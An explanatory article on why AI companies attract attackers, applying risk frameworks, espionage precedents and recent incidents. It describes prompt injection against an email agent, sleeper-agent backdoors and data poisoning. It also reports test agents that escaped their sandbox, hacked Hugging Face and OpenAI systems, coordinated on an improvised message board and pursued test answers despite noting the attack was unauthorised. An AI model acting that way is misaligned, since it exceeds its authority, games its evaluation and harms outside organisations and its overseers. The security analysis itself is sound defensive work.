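# AI systems as hard targets: why attackers want them, how security frameworks apply, and what to monitor

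## What it means to treat an AI system as a hard target

A hard target is one protected well enough that even a capable attacker will probably fail, get caught or spend more effort or money than the prize is worth. The term comes from policing, military planning and espionage. It now applies to companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI), because an advanced model costs a great deal to make and much of its value is in a file of numbers that a thief could copy. Many of these companies also let their models read customers' documents and act on customers' behalf, which gives attackers another reason to try. Treating an AI system as a hard target means deciding which of its parts need protection, from whom and against what kind of harm, and then building defences to that standard.

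### Two meanings of the term

The United Nations guide *Protecting vulnerable targets from terrorist attacks* (2022), written for governments and site operators, uses "hard target" in the physical sense. Hard targets are sites that government officials staff or visit and that usually have strong physical security, such as embassies, military posts and summit meetings. Soft targets are places like stadiums, shopping malls and religious buildings, which have few or no security measures because they are open to the public. No international legal framework defines either term, and their meaning varies with the setting. For AI, the relevant part of the definition is the strong protection, since government officials may never staff or visit a data center.

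Intelligence officers also use "hard target" for a country or organisation that is difficult to spy on. After the invasion of Iraq, a US commission reviewed what American agencies had known about weapons of mass destruction. Its *List of Findings and Recommendations* (2005) called Saddam Hussein's Iraq "a hard target for human intelligence", meaning spying through people. Other methods did little better, because Iraq practised denial and deception, technical barriers hampered the interception of its communications, and overhead imagery had limited use against chemical and biological programmes. More recently, Cyprus Mail's *CIA expands online recruitment of informants to China, Iran, North Korea* (2024) applies the term to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and The Washington Times (2025) quoted the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, using it to describe China. The Lexington Institute's *How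 Quantitative Analysis Of Big Data Could Address The Hard Intelligence Problem* extends it to most terrorist groups, because the usual ways of collecting intelligence often fall short against them.

By that account, how hard a target is depends partly on the attacker's tools. The same commission compared the Soviet Union with al-Qaeda in *Collection*, a chapter of its report. The Soviet state was closed, but it had large factories that satellites could photograph and a hierarchy that communicated in predictable ways, and US agencies came to understand it rather well. Al-Qaeda had no such installations. Its members blended into local society and relied on informal networks, which some of the same collection systems were poorly suited to penetrate.

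An AI company needs to be a hard target in both senses. Locks, guards and well-maintained software protect its servers. Keeping its research from a patient intelligence service is closer to the second sense, because it depends on what staff say, whom they meet and what an outsider can piece together.

Neither meaning implies that a hard target is impregnable. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how attackers might plant hidden behaviour in models, describes states as having large budgets, teams able to sustain operations against hardened targets, and zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Even so, states have few such exploits and may not want to waste one on a minor target, and getting caught brings diplomatic costs and possible retaliation. A simple inequality captures the calculation. Let *V* be the value of success to the attacker,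 *p* the probability of success, *c* the cost of trying, *q* the probability of getting caught and *L* the loss that follows. The attempt pays only if

*pV* > *c* + *qL*

If an attempt has a 5% chance of success and the right-hand side comes to $10 million, the attempt pays once the prize is worth more than $200 million. Defenders can lower *p* and raise *c* and *q*, but they have less control over *V*, which grows as models improve. A company that leaves its defences unchanged for two years while its models become far more capable may therefore stop being a hard target. The inequality is only a rough guide, since governments do not price strategic advantage in dollars and some attackers act out of anger or conviction.

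All of these quantities vary from one attacker to the next, so calling something a hard target is incomplete without specifying the attacker. A company may well be a hard target for amateurs but an easy one for a foreign intelligence service. RAND, an American research institute, takes this into account in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers the unpublished know-how behind strong models. RAND's central question is what security an organisation would probably need to protect a given piece of know-how against an adversary of a given capability. It answers with a series of security levels, each matched to a class of attacker.

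### Attractive, vulnerable, critical, hard

A target is hard if it is likely to defeat the attacker, attractive if it is worth attacking, vulnerable if it is easy to attack, and critical if others depend on it. People arguing about AI security often use "valuable", "exposed" and "important" interchangeably.

The US Department of Homeland Security, or DHS (2010), in its *Risk Lexicon*, gives the distinctions a more exact form. It splits the likelihood of a successful attack into the likelihood that someone attacks, which is a common measure of threat, and the likelihood that the attack succeeds given that someone tries, which is the common measure of vulnerability. Risk depends on both and on the consequences, so a usual way to write it is

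risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence

Of the three factors in risk (threat, vulnerability and consequence), a target's attractiveness raises the threat. Its criticality raises the consequence, because the harm reaches people who may never have dealt with the target. Hardening directly reduces vulnerability. It can also reduce the threat, since defences that an attacker can see may discourage the attempt, which is how DHS defines a deterrent.

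Hardness belongs to the whole target, so it is not quite the opposite of vulnerability, which belongs to a particular route, such as an unpatched server or an administrator with debts. Human attackers also adapt to protective measures, so a company that closes nine routes and leaves the tenth open has mostly redirected them to the tenth.

Official methods sometimes add the properties together. The US Food and Drug Administration's *CARVER + Shock Primer* (2009), which helps food producers find weak points, scores each point in a supply chain from one to ten on seven attributes, including criticality, accessibility, vulnerability and the time the system would need to recover. The assessor sums the scores, and the points with the highest totals count as both the most vulnerable and the most attractive. But a well-protected point where an attack would be a disaster (9 for criticality, 2 for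 vulnerability) gets the same total as an exposed point where an attack would matter little (2 and 9), if their other scores are equal. A total is a reasonable way to decide where to look first, but it does not show whether the remedy is to protect the point better or to depend on it less.

In practice, the most common mismatch is a system that is critical but not hard. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes AI systems spreading rapidly through US government, defence and infrastructure, and treats the continuity of computing power as a national security priority. This supports protecting data centres but doesn't show that anyone has protected them. The United Nations guide notes that closing an infrastructure site to the public does not make it better protected than a soft target, and that the site can be extremely vulnerable without adequate security.

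### The parts of an AI platform

Attackers can target many parts of an AI company. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, describes AI as resting on layers of hardware, data, software and human expertise. "AI platform" here covers all of these, plus the model itself, the suppliers and the user accounts the system can reach.

The example throughout is an imaginary company that trains a model, runs it on servers in a data centre and lets customers send it questions over the internet. The company also sells an agent, a version of the model that can take actions by itself. Customers connect the agent to their email, and it reads incoming messages, drafts replies and sends them.

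| Part | In the example company | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers the model learned in training, stored as files on the servers | Copy them and run the model elsewhere, or alter them |
| Training data | The text, images and code the model learned from | Insert examples that teach it a hidden behaviour |
| Code and methods | Training software and unpublished know-how | Read design documents, or slip a flaw into the code |
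| Chips and data centre | Processors, power supply and cooling | Cut the power or disable the cooling |
| Serving system | Software that receives questions and returns answers | Read customers' conversations, or swap in an altered model |
| Agent | The email assistant and its access to inboxes | Send a message with hidden instructions for it to follow |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers, administrators | Bribe, blackmail or deceive someone with access |
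| Suppliers | Chip makers, cloud hosts, authors of shared software | Tamper with a product that the company installs and trusts |

A company can isolate some of these parts more fully than others. Weights are files that a company can, in principle, confine to a few machines. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker noted that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, but expected them to move the files back into data centres. Know-how can't be confined in this way because it is spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories. RAND points out that a brief chat or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on.

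The agent raises a different difficulty because its usefulness comes from access to other people's accounts. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what mattered most for AI security. Rules for what agents may do in outside systems ranked third in importance, ahead of hardware protection for weights. Some authors disclose a conflict of interest, as they work for firms that sell AI security services, so the ranking is best read as informed opinion.

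### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harms to a system by which of three aims they undermine. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it works when its users need it.

A state trying to hold back a rival's AI project could attack its confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the options as a ladder of escalation. The first step is espionage, which breaches confidentiality. The next is covert sabotage, which attacks integrity. Insiders might tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The step above that is open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants,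 which take away availability. The ladder is a strategic forecast, not a record of events, but it shows why a company that guards only against theft leaves integrity and availability unprotected.

Integrity is the least intuitive of the three aims because nothing goes missing. *AI Integrity* gives the example of a military drone with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. The drone passes its tests, then fails to engage any target that carries the enemy's marking. *America's Endangered AI* adds that attackers may pursue any of the three aims to make leaders doubt that their AI systems will work in a crisis. A rumour of tampering might create almost as much doubt as actual tampering.

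The example company could be a hard target for weight theft and still be a soft target for mailbox theft. An outsider could email a customer and hide instructions in the message. If the agent follows them and forwards the customer's contracts, confidentiality has failed even though nobody broke into the data centre. A claim that a system is a hard target should therefore specify the asset and the attacker's aim, as well as the attacker.

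### Three test cases

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that models still under test, and models built to speed up AI research, tempt a rival state more than models on public sale, because they are likely to be more advanced. This makes them attractive targets, but they are not yet critical in the ordinary sense, since few people outside the laboratory rely on them. The effects of tampering at this stage could still carry over into products that many people will rely on later.

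A model the public cannot reach can still be easy to attack, because researchers need to run, change and copy it to do their work, and each of them is a possible route in. The Cipher Brief article also cites a view among some experts that commercial security products and current best practice cannot protect any internet-connected system from a determined state. If they are right, such a model could be a hard target for criminals but not for determined states, the attackers who want it most.

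Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), American companies such as Meta pioneered the practice and Chinese ones such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it. The speaker in *Security* set such models aside as "a whole other situation", which is correct for theft, since nobody needs to steal weights that are already public. The developer may still have plenty to protect if its training data and methods are secret.

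Availability needs little protection, because thousands of copies on thousands of machines leave no single place to attack. Integrity needs more, because an attacker can download the model, plant a backdoor and offer the altered copy under the original name. The path from publisher to user therefore has to be hard to attack. A publisher can post a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file, and users can check their copy against it. This check detects tampering after release, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher released it.

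**A small firm's chatbot with access to medical records.** Suppose a clinic's software supplier rents a model from a large developer and connects it to patients' files. The supplier holds no model weights or secret methods, and a foreign intelligence service may never have heard of it. The chatbot would still be attractive to criminals who sell or ransom personal data, and it is probably vulnerable if the supplier has no security staff. It is critical if the clinic's doctors need it to open the files, because they may have to turn patients away when it fails. Otherwise, a failure will only slow them down.

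Making this system a hard target takes much less than protecting a frontier laboratory, since the likely attacker has a smaller budget and easier victims elsewhere. The most useful step may be to limit the chatbot to the file of the patient who has logged in. An attacker who tricks it then gets one record instead of the whole database, which makes the attack less rewarding as well as less harmful. The supplier should be more careful about training a model on the records. A former CIA official, writing in The Cipher Brief, describes model inversion, in which an attacker recovers recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's training data just by querying the model. A model trained on patients' files could leak them in a similar way, and its weights would then need the same protection as the files.

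## Why AI platforms attract attackers

The argument that AI companies make attractive targets has four premises:

1. Their assets are worth a great deal to an attacker.
2. Those assets sit in a few places.
3. Taking or damaging them costs far less than building them.
4. The companies' defences lag behind what attackers can do.

If all four premises hold, capable attackers will try. In the inequality from the previous section, *pV* > *c* + *qL*, the first two premises make *V* large, the third makes *c* small by comparison, and the fourth keeps *p* high enough to matter. None covers the chance of getting caught (*q*) or the resulting loss (*L*), so the argument also needs *qL* to be small. *America's Endangered AI* (Heiding and Inglis) presents much of this argument and supports it with examples from other industries.

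### What attackers want

Heiding and Inglis name three aims of attackers who target AI platforms. Attackers want to steal or corrupt intellectual property, such as training data and model weights, to strengthen their own industries, demand a ransom or weaken the victim. They want to compromise tools that rely on AI, which would disrupt services such as fraud detection, logistics and medical diagnosis. They also want to undermine users' trust in the systems they attack.

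Attackers gain more from disrupting an AI platform as more businesses come to rely on the same few models. In June 2026, a US government export order led the AI developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every user. Businesses that had built the models into their work stopped mid-task, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, and users abroad did not get the more widely used model back until 1 July. An attacker who caused the same outage would do similar damage.

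Attackers also want two other things that get less attention in the essay. One is users' data and the accounts that an agent can reach. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Lohn (2026) describes people who record all their conversations so that an AI system can draw on them. The recordings include things they might once have told only a therapist or a spouse, and they are easy to steal and useful for blackmail. Companies are also writing down their know-how for AI agents to use. A thief with the blueprints for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the most advanced chips, would still struggle to keep it running, because that takes decades of experience. Once engineers write that experience down, a thief can copy it too.

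In *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Lin (2026) describes mass data acquisition as part of a Chinese state programme to gain intelligence, economic leverage and better AI. If that is right, a chatbot company's stored conversations would interest even a state with no use for its models. The example company's email assistant offers attackers more, because whoever controls it can send messages in a customer's name.

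Attackers also want computing power. Lohn notes that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips despite export controls, which gives some idea of the demand. An intruder who takes over a company's servers can use its chips without smuggling them. Large jobs would probably show up in the company's usage records, so this kind of theft suits a criminal who wants a little free computing better than a state that wants to train a model.

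### Precedents in other industries

Heiding and Inglis begin with Nortel Networks, once Canada's largest technology company. Chinese hackers broke into its systems in 2004 and took its patents and technical knowledge. Five years later Nortel went bankrupt, and Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, moved into the market it had left. It is unclear whether the theft caused the collapse, because Nortel had also suffered badly from the end of the telecoms boom and an accounting scandal.

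Their other main example, American Superconductor (AMSC), is stronger because a US court examined it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* reports that Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, had agreed to buy more than $800 million of products and services from AMSC. Instead, it persuaded the head of an engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary to join Sinovel and secretly download the source code that regulates the flow of electricity from turbines to the grid. The court found that AMSC lost more than $550 million. The company also cut almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

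Sinovel paid a fine of $1.5 million, the legal maximum, and agreed to pay $57.5 million to AMSC and $850,000 to other victims. So *q* was 1 and *L* was about $60 million, while the bill Sinovel had tried to avoid was more than $800 million. Legal fees and lost business abroad would add to *L*, but they would have to be enormous to make the theft unprofitable.

Heiding and Inglis also cite a catalogue by researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley. They say it lists over 300 serious cases between 1995 and 2024 in which Chinese actors spied through computer networks or stole intellectual property, and that American defences failed every time. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) appears to be the source, since it comes from the same two universities and covers the same years. Kao has also written a paper with Heiding (Kao, 2025).

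Kao and Tadepalli's March 2026 paper supports about a third of the figure of 300. They found 164 publicly disclosed attempts at economic espionage against US firms and attribute 129 of them to China. Of those 129, which include thefts by employees as well as hacking, 103 succeeded. The figure of 300 may rest on a broader definition or other data.

The true number of thefts is surely higher than 103, because the study covers only publicly reported cases. It also leaves out thefts of only customer data. CSIS, a Washington research institute whose list of cases the study draws on, counted 104 reported instances of Chinese cyber-espionage in one decade.

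Kao and Tadepalli compared targeted firms with others in the same industry and found that revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years of a successful theft. Failed attempts had no such effect, which suggests that losing the information caused the decline. Before the attacks, the firms that lost information did not differ significantly from those where the theft failed on any characteristic the study compared, so it is less likely that the decline came from poor management that also weakened security.

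A leading AI developer resembles the firms in this sample. In over half the cases, the victim was one of the three largest public companies in its narrow industry. Semiconductors were targeted most often. Of the targeted industries, 88% had both military and civilian uses, compared with 47% of industries in general.

But the victims' losses are a poor measure of *V*, the attacker's gain. US exports in the targeted sectors fell by about 40% over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China picked up the lost share of world markets. China may have gained in ways that export figures miss, for example by replacing imports with its own products.

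### How long a stolen model stays valuable

RAND calls model weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, because they contain the results of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, adds that for many providers the trained model is the entire product. A competitor that stole it could adapt it and sell access at very little extra cost.

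However, anyone can download a fairly good model for free. Lohn estimates that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, are about half a year behind the American leaders. A thief gains only the difference in value between the stolen model and the best one available without stealing. If a leading model is worth $1 billion to a state and a free one is worth $850 million, successfully stealing the leading model gains the state $150 million. With the earlier figures (a 5% chance of success and $10 million for cost and risk), an attempt is worthwhile only if success would gain more than $200 million, so the state should download the free model.

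The espionage data partly support this objection. Kao and Tadepalli found that revenue losses were largest in industries that spend relatively little on research. They favor the explanation that technology in faster-moving industries soon becomes obsolete anyway, though they treat it only as suggestive. If they are right, this would apply especially to AI, which moves faster than almost any industry in their sample.

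However, an average lag of six months can hide a much larger gap in a particular skill. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, software that runs code inside web browsers. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of them. For a state that wants the model for hacking, the free alternative could be worth much less than $850 million.

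The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. Someone who stole the weights might, because the company's account checks and monitoring would no longer apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen closed models would carry risks similar to those of open-weight models, potentially without any of the mitigations.

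A narrow technology gap between two countries may do little to weaken the motive for spying. American University's *Who spies on whom?* (2024) summarises research by William Akoto, who found that state-sponsored economic cyber-espionage is more common between countries with similar manufacturing strengths and technology.

But China's motives are mixed. In Lohn's view, American companies are racing to build the most capable system, while Chinese companies are trying to reach the most users with cheap, good-enough models. China blocks American AI services, and its leaders worry that foreign models may carry their designers' views or hidden triggers. They would have the same reason to distrust stolen weights. The first premise is therefore stronger for specialised uses such as hacking, where a team can test the model's output, than for a model a government would build into its own institutions.

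### Valuable files and scattered know-how

Frontier AI is concentrated in a few countries and companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind it. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, estimates that a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up a few terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive.

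A company that serves many customers can't keep this file in one place, though. As *CloakLM* notes, developers tend to train models on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters but serve them from rented chips, shared data centres and sites in many regions. Having many copies makes theft easier, because any one of them gives a thief the whole file, but it also makes disruption harder, because the other sites keep running if an attacker shuts one down.

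The most valuable secrets may not be in the weights. A method that halves the computing power needed for training would help with every later model, whereas the weights of any one model soon become outdated. Methods are also harder to confine than a file, and Brundage doubts that companies can afford to protect a large share of them.

In reply, Brundage argues that insights are valuable only because they help someone with enough hardware to make better weights or use them more effectively. This suggests that a state with its own large data centres may gain more from stealing the methods, while a group with a few servers can do little with them and would prefer a finished model. Know-how is an exception to the second premise because it is spread among many people, but that also gives an attacker more people to approach, so it hardly makes the company less attractive.

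### The price of taking and the price of using

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes RAND's judgement that stealing a model's weights could, in some cases, let an attacker use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. Brundage uses Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, as an example of what the most ambitious attacks cost. It reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and he expects individual training runs to cost more than that soon, if they don't already.

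The gap between the cost of training a leading AI model and the cost of breaking in is likely to grow. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, training costs at the leading edge multiply by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $200 million today would cost between $1.6 billion and $8.6 billion in three years. The cost of breaking in rises only if defenders raise it, and AI is pushing it down. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt by an AI model to take over a simulated corporate network cost about £65. No public model completed the takeover, but by July the strongest closed models were completing a 32-step simulated network in six or seven out of ten attempts. An AI company should be better defended than the networks in these tests.

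A thief who steals a model also needs chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 20 chips with 140 gigabytes apiece, and the thief would need a few more chips for working space. Any serious intelligence service can afford that many, and they would be enough to search for software flaws or analyse documents. Serving millions of customers would take far more, so the need for chips is a much bigger obstacle to commercial theft than to espionage.

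Even a thief who wants to use a stolen model commercially can work around a shortage of chips. The Cipher Brief describes a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers would use a stolen model to train smaller ones that need fewer chips. This technique is called distillation, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has already used it to transfer reasoning skills from its own R1 model to smaller models.

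But a rival that can distil a stolen model can also distil one it accesses as a paying customer. It can send questions through the public interface and train its own model on the answers without breaking in. Just Security, which publishes legal and policy analysis, notes that distillation provides capabilities more cheaply than training from scratch. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* attributes the steady lag of a few months between American and Chinese models largely to distillation. The lag is weak evidence for that, because Chinese developers could also keep pace by reading published research and finding ways to work with fewer chips.

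The copies do seem to be worse than the originals. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports a White House memorandum's finding that they did not reproduce the full capabilities of American models. Brundage similarly notes that R1 did not match OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if DeepSeek did train it partly on OpenAI's outputs.

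Being able to copy a model cheaply through distillation therefore makes a break-in less valuable, but not worthless. A company that blocks distillation and does nothing else unintentionally makes its weights more worth stealing, because its rivals fall further behind.

### Why defences lag

Security varies widely between developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitments. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

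Brundage attributes the lag partly to the way security slows research. Restricting access to a model means fewer people can help improve it, and no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved the pace of research would be untenable. A company might also suffer a theft that the public never hears about, which would harm its users and its country but do little damage to the company itself.

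Firms in other industries seem to have reacted weakly even after thefts. Kao and Tadepalli found that victims kept patenting with inventors in China as much as before and did not leave the Chinese market. The firms also did not hire fewer Chinese science graduates, which would have been unlawful discrimination anyway. Executives barely mentioned the thefts on calls with investors. Kao and Tadepalli could not tell from the data whether the firms had tightened their internal access controls, which would have been a more sensible response.

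The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. Thefts may have gone unnoticed, since copying a file leaves the original in place and some of the cases that Kao and Tadepalli collected went on for years. Alternatively, attackers may have met their needs through distillation and stolen know-how, or the defences may have been better than critics assumed.

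Brundage also gives reasons to think the lag is temporary. Internet security depends on a small number of private keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and their owners routinely keep them safe. Weights have some of the same advantages, since hardly anyone needs direct access to them and the files are so large that a data centre can slow their theft by limiting outgoing transfer speeds. He thinks good design could make a model more expensive to steal than to recreate, which would reverse the third premise as well as the fourth.

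### Models that nobody outside has used

Most of the objections so far assume that the model is already on sale, so a rival can study it, distil it or wait for a free equivalent. A rival can do none of these with an unreleased model. In April 2026, Lohn used the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the public could not use, and argued that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do.

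The earlier a model is stolen, the longer its weights are also useful to the thief. Suppose a free model catches up six months after release, and the thief needs two months to get the stolen model working. A theft on release day gives the thief four months of use, and each month earlier adds another, so a theft three months before release gives seven. A company that holds a model back for safety testing therefore also extends the period in which it is worth stealing.

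Some of the benefits would outlast that period. The Cipher Brief warns that if the stolen model can automate AI research or produce training data, a rival could use it to build its own next generation of models. The rival might then no longer need the stolen model by the time a free one caught up with it.

Attackers may also find other valuable files. Lohn notes that companies with such models hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered, unfixed software vulnerabilities. A list of these is a far smaller file than a set of weights, and a thief needs no special chips to use it. The list loses value as software makers issue patches, but many organisations install them slowly.

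All of this raises *V*, but keeping a model private may lower *p*. Fewer people can reach it, no customer can probe it, and its copies may all sit in one tightly controlled cluster. The company loses much of this benefit if hundreds of its own researchers can copy the files.

### When sabotage pays and theft does not

Unlike a thief, a saboteur does not need to be able to use the system it targets, so several of the objections to theft do not apply to sabotage. A state that has too few chips to run a stolen model, or does not trust it enough to try, could still benefit from setting a rival back by six months. Free models do not reduce that benefit much, because the benefit depends on how much the victim relies on its own systems.

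Sabotage can also be cheap. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. With a 5% chance of success and no risk of discovery, a $20,000 attack would be worthwhile on average if the attacker valued the damage at more than $400,000.

The risk of discovery greatly raises the value an attack must have to be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates with sanctions costing $500 million. The expected loss is $50 million, and the attack now has to be worth about $1 billion. A paralysed data centre is also easy to notice. Open sabotage therefore makes most sense in a war or a severe crisis, when the attacker already expects retaliation or no longer fears it.

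Covert sabotage keeps *q* low. The Cipher Brief cites experiments in which "sleeper agent" models passed researchers' evaluations despite their hidden behaviour, and suggests that China could use similar methods against systems meant for US infrastructure or defence. The attacker may not need much access. Lohn mentions research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in a model.

Theft and sabotage can also conflict. A state that has been secretly reading a company's research has good reason to keep the company running, since an attack could reveal its access and end its supply of research. It might steal for years and use the same access for sabotage only in a crisis.

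## Attacks on AI companies so far

Several attacks on AI companies are publicly known. The attackers include a small team of security researchers, a Google engineer with plans for a company in China, contractors at Anthropic's suppliers, and AI agents that nobody had told to attack anyone. They reached private code, confidential designs and employees' accounts. The public record contains no confirmed theft of a leading developer's secret model weights.

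### Outside intruders

Early in 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, cites a New York Times report that the intruder copied details of the company's AI designs from the posts. The intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

A later intrusion got closer to OpenAI's core systems. In July 2026, three researchers in India from the security company Hacktron AI entered OpenAI employees' accounts with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. According to ABC Color's *Un equipo de investigadores jaqueó a OpenAI con Claude* (2026), they began on 23 July, when they found a flaw in Discourse, the outside software that runs OpenAI's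 community forum. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write code to exploit the flaw, but the code did not work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and the next day the new model wrote code that worked.

The forum's server held tokens, digital credentials that keep a user signed in. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that the researchers could read those users' ChatGPT conversations and could have moved on to connected email and Slack accounts. One employee's account also gave access to OpenAI's private code. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that the team proposed a change to that code on 25 July to prove they had access, then stopped. The researchers say they did not study or download the code. They reported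 the flaws to OpenAI, which fixed them within about 14 hours and paid a $6,500 bounty.

Hacktron says in a timeline quoted in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* that it went from the first discovery to the code in less than 72 hours. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, thinks the same work would have taken him two to three months without Claude, and that newer models could cut it to less than a day. His company benefits from such claims, but they have some support, since one model failed and its successor succeeded a day later.

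The attack was also cheap. It was part of a project that also found flaws in the systems of Slack, Zoom and Meta. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* reports that the whole project took three people two months and cost less than $3,000 in AI usage. The cost of trying, *c*, was therefore at most six person-months of skilled labour plus $3,000. A criminal would probably have paid more, because Hacktron had a version of Claude with looser restrictions that Anthropic offers only to qualified security professionals. A criminal would also have risked prosecution, unlike a bounty hunter who follows the programme's rules.

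CBS News infers that a hostile state could probably do the same, possibly faster. That seems right for employees' accounts and code. It is less clear for weights, because Hacktron never tried to get from an employee's account to the servers that hold them, and an attacker who got that far would still have to copy a very large file unnoticed. The proposed code change is a more direct worry. Another engineer would normally review such a change before it took effect, but may check it less carefully if it seems to come from a colleague.

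Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, had already found a similar weakness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) says the flaw could have exposed the credentials Codex uses to reach code on GitHub, a service where developers store software. The discovery is not evidence that attackers used the flaw. Still, in both cases the danger came from what an account or agent was connected to, as with the example company's email assistant.

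### AI agents as attackers

AI models caused the largest incident on record without a human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

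The agents were looking for answers to the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they improvised during the incident. Some agents carried on even after noting in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised.

By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They also obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the loss as a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it checked that its own published software was clean. Tampering would have mattered more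 than the data theft because an altered model or package could have spread to everyone who downloaded it.

The agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, a group of linked servers, but the company says they did not affect customers' data or its products. They also used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, an AI cloud company. Modal says in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that the agents did not compromise Modal's own platform.

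Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days of 11 July, when the agents first ran code on its servers. It published its disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from routine noise, flagged the attack. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally have taken days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. Staff instead used an open-weight model running on Hugging Face's own machines.

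OpenAI took longer to understand what was happening. The agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, 54 days before the 19 July alert that led investigators to the full story. An internal team had seen some of this behaviour in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff closed one route and rebuilt the affected system. But the leaders of that response did not know about the message board and lacked evidence that others at OpenAI already had. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

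These attackers do not fit the inequality *pV* > *c* + *qL* very well. They sought a better test score and did not get one. Most already had the answer that OpenAI's grader checked for, but they kept searching because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. They also had little to lose from getting caught, since the sanctions and prosecution that make *L* large for a company or a state give an agent little reason to stop. Protection against such an attacker depends almost entirely on lowering *p* and raising *c*. An AI company also has to apply that protection to its own test systems, where this attack started.

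Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour and found three cases in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000. In one of them, the model accessed several hundred rows of a live database. Anthropic attributes the incidents to outside test environments that were mistakenly connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access. The rate therefore mostly reflects how often a test was set up wrongly, and it can't be used to predict how often a model would break out of a properly closed one.

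### Insiders

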